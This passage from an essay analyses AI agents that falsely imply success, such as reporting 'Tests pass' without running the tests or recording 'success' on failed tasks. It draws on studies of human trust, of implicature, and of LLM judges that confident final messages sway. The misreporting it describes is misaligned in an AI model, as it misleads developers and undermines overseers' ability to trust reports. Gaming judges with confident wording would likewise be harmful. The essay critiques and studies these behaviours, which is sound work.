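A report that didn't admit failure was right 37% of the time in OverclaimBench and 93% of the time in the customer service study. The difference comes from the share of tasks that agents complete, *s*, and the share of failures that they don't admit, *m*. If agents report every success, the chance that such a report is right is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*). In OverclaimBench, *s* was 0.32 and *m* was 0.80. In the customer service study, they were 0.82 and 0.36.

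The gap is due more to how many tasks the agents completed than to how often they admitted failure. If the OverclaimBench agents had admitted failures as often as the customer-service agents did, the 37% would have risen to about 57%. If they had instead completed as many tasks, it would have risen to about 85%.

For the same reason, reports can become more reliable while agents become less candid. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, a larger share of the incomplete reviews came with misleading reports. But agents also completed more reviews, so the chance that a report without an admission was right rose from about 48% to 69%.

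The developer's best guide is his agent's record on the kind of task he gives it. He could pick past reports at random and check their traces for a test run after the last edit. If he checks 20 and finds such a run for every one, as many as 14% of the agent's reports could still lack one, at the usual 95% confidence level. If he checks 60 and every one has a run, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

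### How people respond to confident wording

Few readers make calculations like these. They react to wording, and confident wording tends to persuade them.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. The participants saw hard geography questions in English and in their other language, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the answer about 65% of the time on average, and 79% in Japanese. These openings came from real model answers to other questions, on which GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong about 15% of the time.

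"Tests pass" may be more persuasive because it contains no expression of certainty. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

Confident wording can also make readers surer of themselves. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made decisions with an AI's advice were more confident in those decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

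The closest experiment to a task report comes from Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes pieces and an AI worker places them. The person can't see the board, so he depends on the worker's message about what it did. The 210 participants took that person's position and decided whether to accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one version of the messages:

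| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges that the researchers added only to wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

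With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. An exact description helped them notice errors, although it didn't make the worker sound less confident. A report such as "The 12 parser tests pass" should help a developer in the same way, because the developer can compare what the agent ran with what they wanted.

An agent shouldn't simply sound less sure, because people are less likely to accept a correct move when it is hedged. When the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged about half of the wrong moves, people caught many more errors and still accepted most correct moves. The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to where hedges belonged, and it put them on 13 correct moves as well as 29 wrong ones. People accepted 49% of the hedged correct moves, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge.

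An agent that didn't run the tests has an easier task than the puzzle worker, because it can check its trace to see whether it ran them and doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The drawback of reporting "not run" is that it marks a missing check rather than an error, and most untested edits in the date-parser example are fine. But the developer can run the missing tests in four minutes, whereas the participants who saw hedges couldn't look at the board.

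The participants judged recordings of a game and lost nothing by accepting a bad move, so people may be more careful with their own software.

### Automated judges

Many companies use a second language model to read an agent's record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models in this role on about 300 of the customer-service runs, with several sets of instructions, and measured their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

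The best result of any judge, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's final message. The same model scored 0.58 with the message included. Giving it the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, raised the score only to 0.63.

The judges also rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. That alone doesn't show a bias, since an admission is good evidence of failure. A small follow-up test gives stronger evidence of one. Advani had a model rewrite the last messages of honest failures to confidently announce success, leaving the rest of each record unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases.

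A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in the records, scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people could review only 10% of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

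All five judges are now old models, and newer ones may do better. They may also err in the other direction. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that, on four of five datasets, false claims of failure misled judges more often than false claims of success did.

A main agent reading a subagent's final message is in much the same position as these judges. It would do better to check the database or run the tests than to rely on whether the message sounds right.

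### Trust after a false implication

A reader may find out that nobody ran the tests, even though the agent implied that it had. Scholars disagree about how much it matters that a false claim was implied rather than stated. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker holds that speakers take full responsibility only for what they state, while Jörg Meibauer thinks they are just as committed to what they implicate.

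Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) tested how ordinary people treat such speakers in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*. In one story, a manager asks why there is no projector in the conference room. Adam answers that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe answers only, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday." Both answers lead the manager to think Louis took the projector. In fact, someone had misplaced it, and Louis had used a different one.

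Each participant read one of four such stories and then chose which of the two speakers to trust on an unrelated matter, such as finding a good kindergarten. Of the 41 who had understood what the less direct speaker implied, 30 (73%) chose that speaker. In a repeat of the experiment, 35 of 50 (70%) did. But when participants had to choose which speaker to punish, for example with an unpleasant assignment, they showed no significant preference in either experiment. People seem to hold both speakers responsible but lose less trust in the one who only implied the falsehood.

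Confidence had a larger effect. When a confident speaker and an unsure one were both wrong, 31 of 37 participants preferred to trust the unsure speaker, and 27 chose to punish the confident one.

If users treat agents the same way, an agent that hasn't run the tests will lose less trust by writing "Tests pass" than by writing "I ran the tests." Training that relies on users' ratings could then favor misleading omissions over false statements. This is a guess, because the participants judged people, and each had to choose between two speakers who were both wrong.

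The agent's defense, "I never said I ran them," would be true but weak. Mazzarella and colleagues distinguish cancelling an implicature from plausibly denying it. In an example they adapt from Grice, Mary fears that her husband is having an affair, and Susy tells her, "I saw your husband with a woman the other day at the cinema." Susy knew the woman was his sister. She could have cancelled the implicature by saying so at once, but she can't plausibly deny afterwards that she suggested an affair. An agent that knew what the developer needed to decide would find it similarly hard to deny that "Tests pass" suggested a test run.

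### If everyone knows that agents skip checks

If agents often skip checks and everyone knows it, then perhaps "Tests pass" no longer implies that anyone ran the tests, and an agent that wrote it without running them would mislead nobody. In Grice's pattern for working out an implicature, which the handout *Grice's System* reproduces, the hearer first notes that there is no reason to think the speaker is ignoring the maxims, but a developer who has read about OverclaimBench has such a reason.

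Experiments on conversation give this objection some support. Pouscoulous and Dulcinati note in *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts* that Grice made no direct prediction about uncooperative speakers. But his account suggests that hearers should not draw conclusions from what such speakers leave out, and the developer's conclusion depends on the absence of the words "not run" from the report.

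In *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures* (Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous, 2025), 195 people played a card game with clues such as "On the winning card, some of the symbols are stars." Players who took "some" to mean "not all" had to reject a visible card that showed only stars and choose a hidden one. Players chose the hidden card more often when they believed a cooperative partner who knew the answer was giving the clues than when the clues simply appeared on the screen. Porrini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people drew more implicatures from a partner than from a competitor.

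An unreliable agent, however, differs from an opponent in a competitive game, where both players know that neither is supposed to help the other. A developer who gives an agent a bug to fix expects it to help, even if he doubts that it will do so carefully. The standard still applies to the agent even when he doubts that the agent will meet it.

Grice had a similar distinction in mind when he hoped to show that cooperation in conversation is reasonable and not merely common. On roads where many drivers speed, a pedestrian should look carefully before crossing, but he can still object when a speeding car nearly hits him.

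A rule can lapse, though, if people ignore it and nobody minds. The rule against unchecked reports hasn't lapsed, because developers evidently mind when agents break it. In more than a fifth of the cases of pushback that Tang and colleagues collected, an agent had misreported its work.

People also keep relying on AI after learning that it can be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a large study by Naito and Shirado in which people who treated an AI as an authority on the future gave up guaranteed rewards, and the effect persisted even when its predictions failed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites another study in which people with access to an AI checked fewer facts when answering medical questions and did worse. One reason may be effort, since *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that people may prefer to accept an easy answer from an AI when checking it is hard.

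This evidence has limits. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its advice, so readers do learn something from experience. Continued reliance shows that readers still draw the conclusion, but it doesn't show that they are right to. It is still enough to support the claim that unchecked reports mislead people, because a report that gives a reader a false belief misleads him even if he should have known better.

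Both sides also have a practical reason to preserve the implication that "Tests pass" means the agent ran the tests. Suppose 80 of 100 "Tests pass" reports are based on a test run, and a run takes 4 minutes. If agents write "not run" on the other 20, the developer spends 80 minutes running those tests himself. If he can't tell from "Tests pass" whether the agent ran them, he has to run the tests for all 100. That takes 400 minutes, 320 of which go to repeating tests the agents have already run.

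In an older set of runs in Advani's study, agents built on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 worked on a benchmark called AppWorld and ended each task by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" 2,602 times and never recorded "fail", so their "success" meant only that the agent had stopped. The other two designs sometimes recorded "fail", but of the failed tasks they labelled at all, they marked about 76% as successes. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

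The objection succeeds where both sides have openly given up the expectation that the agent will either run the tests or warn that it didn't. A team might write in its instructions, "Treat 'Tests pass' from this agent as a prediction, because the server runs the tests." If the agent has those instructions too, its report no longer implies that it ran anything. General knowledge that agents are unreliable doesn't have this effect, because the agent can't infer from it that this developer has given up the expectation.

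A developer who privately distrusts the agent won't be misled by "Tests pass", because he doesn't believe that the agent ran the tests, and he would be sensible to run them himself. If he then finds that the agent never ran them, he can still object that it should have told him.
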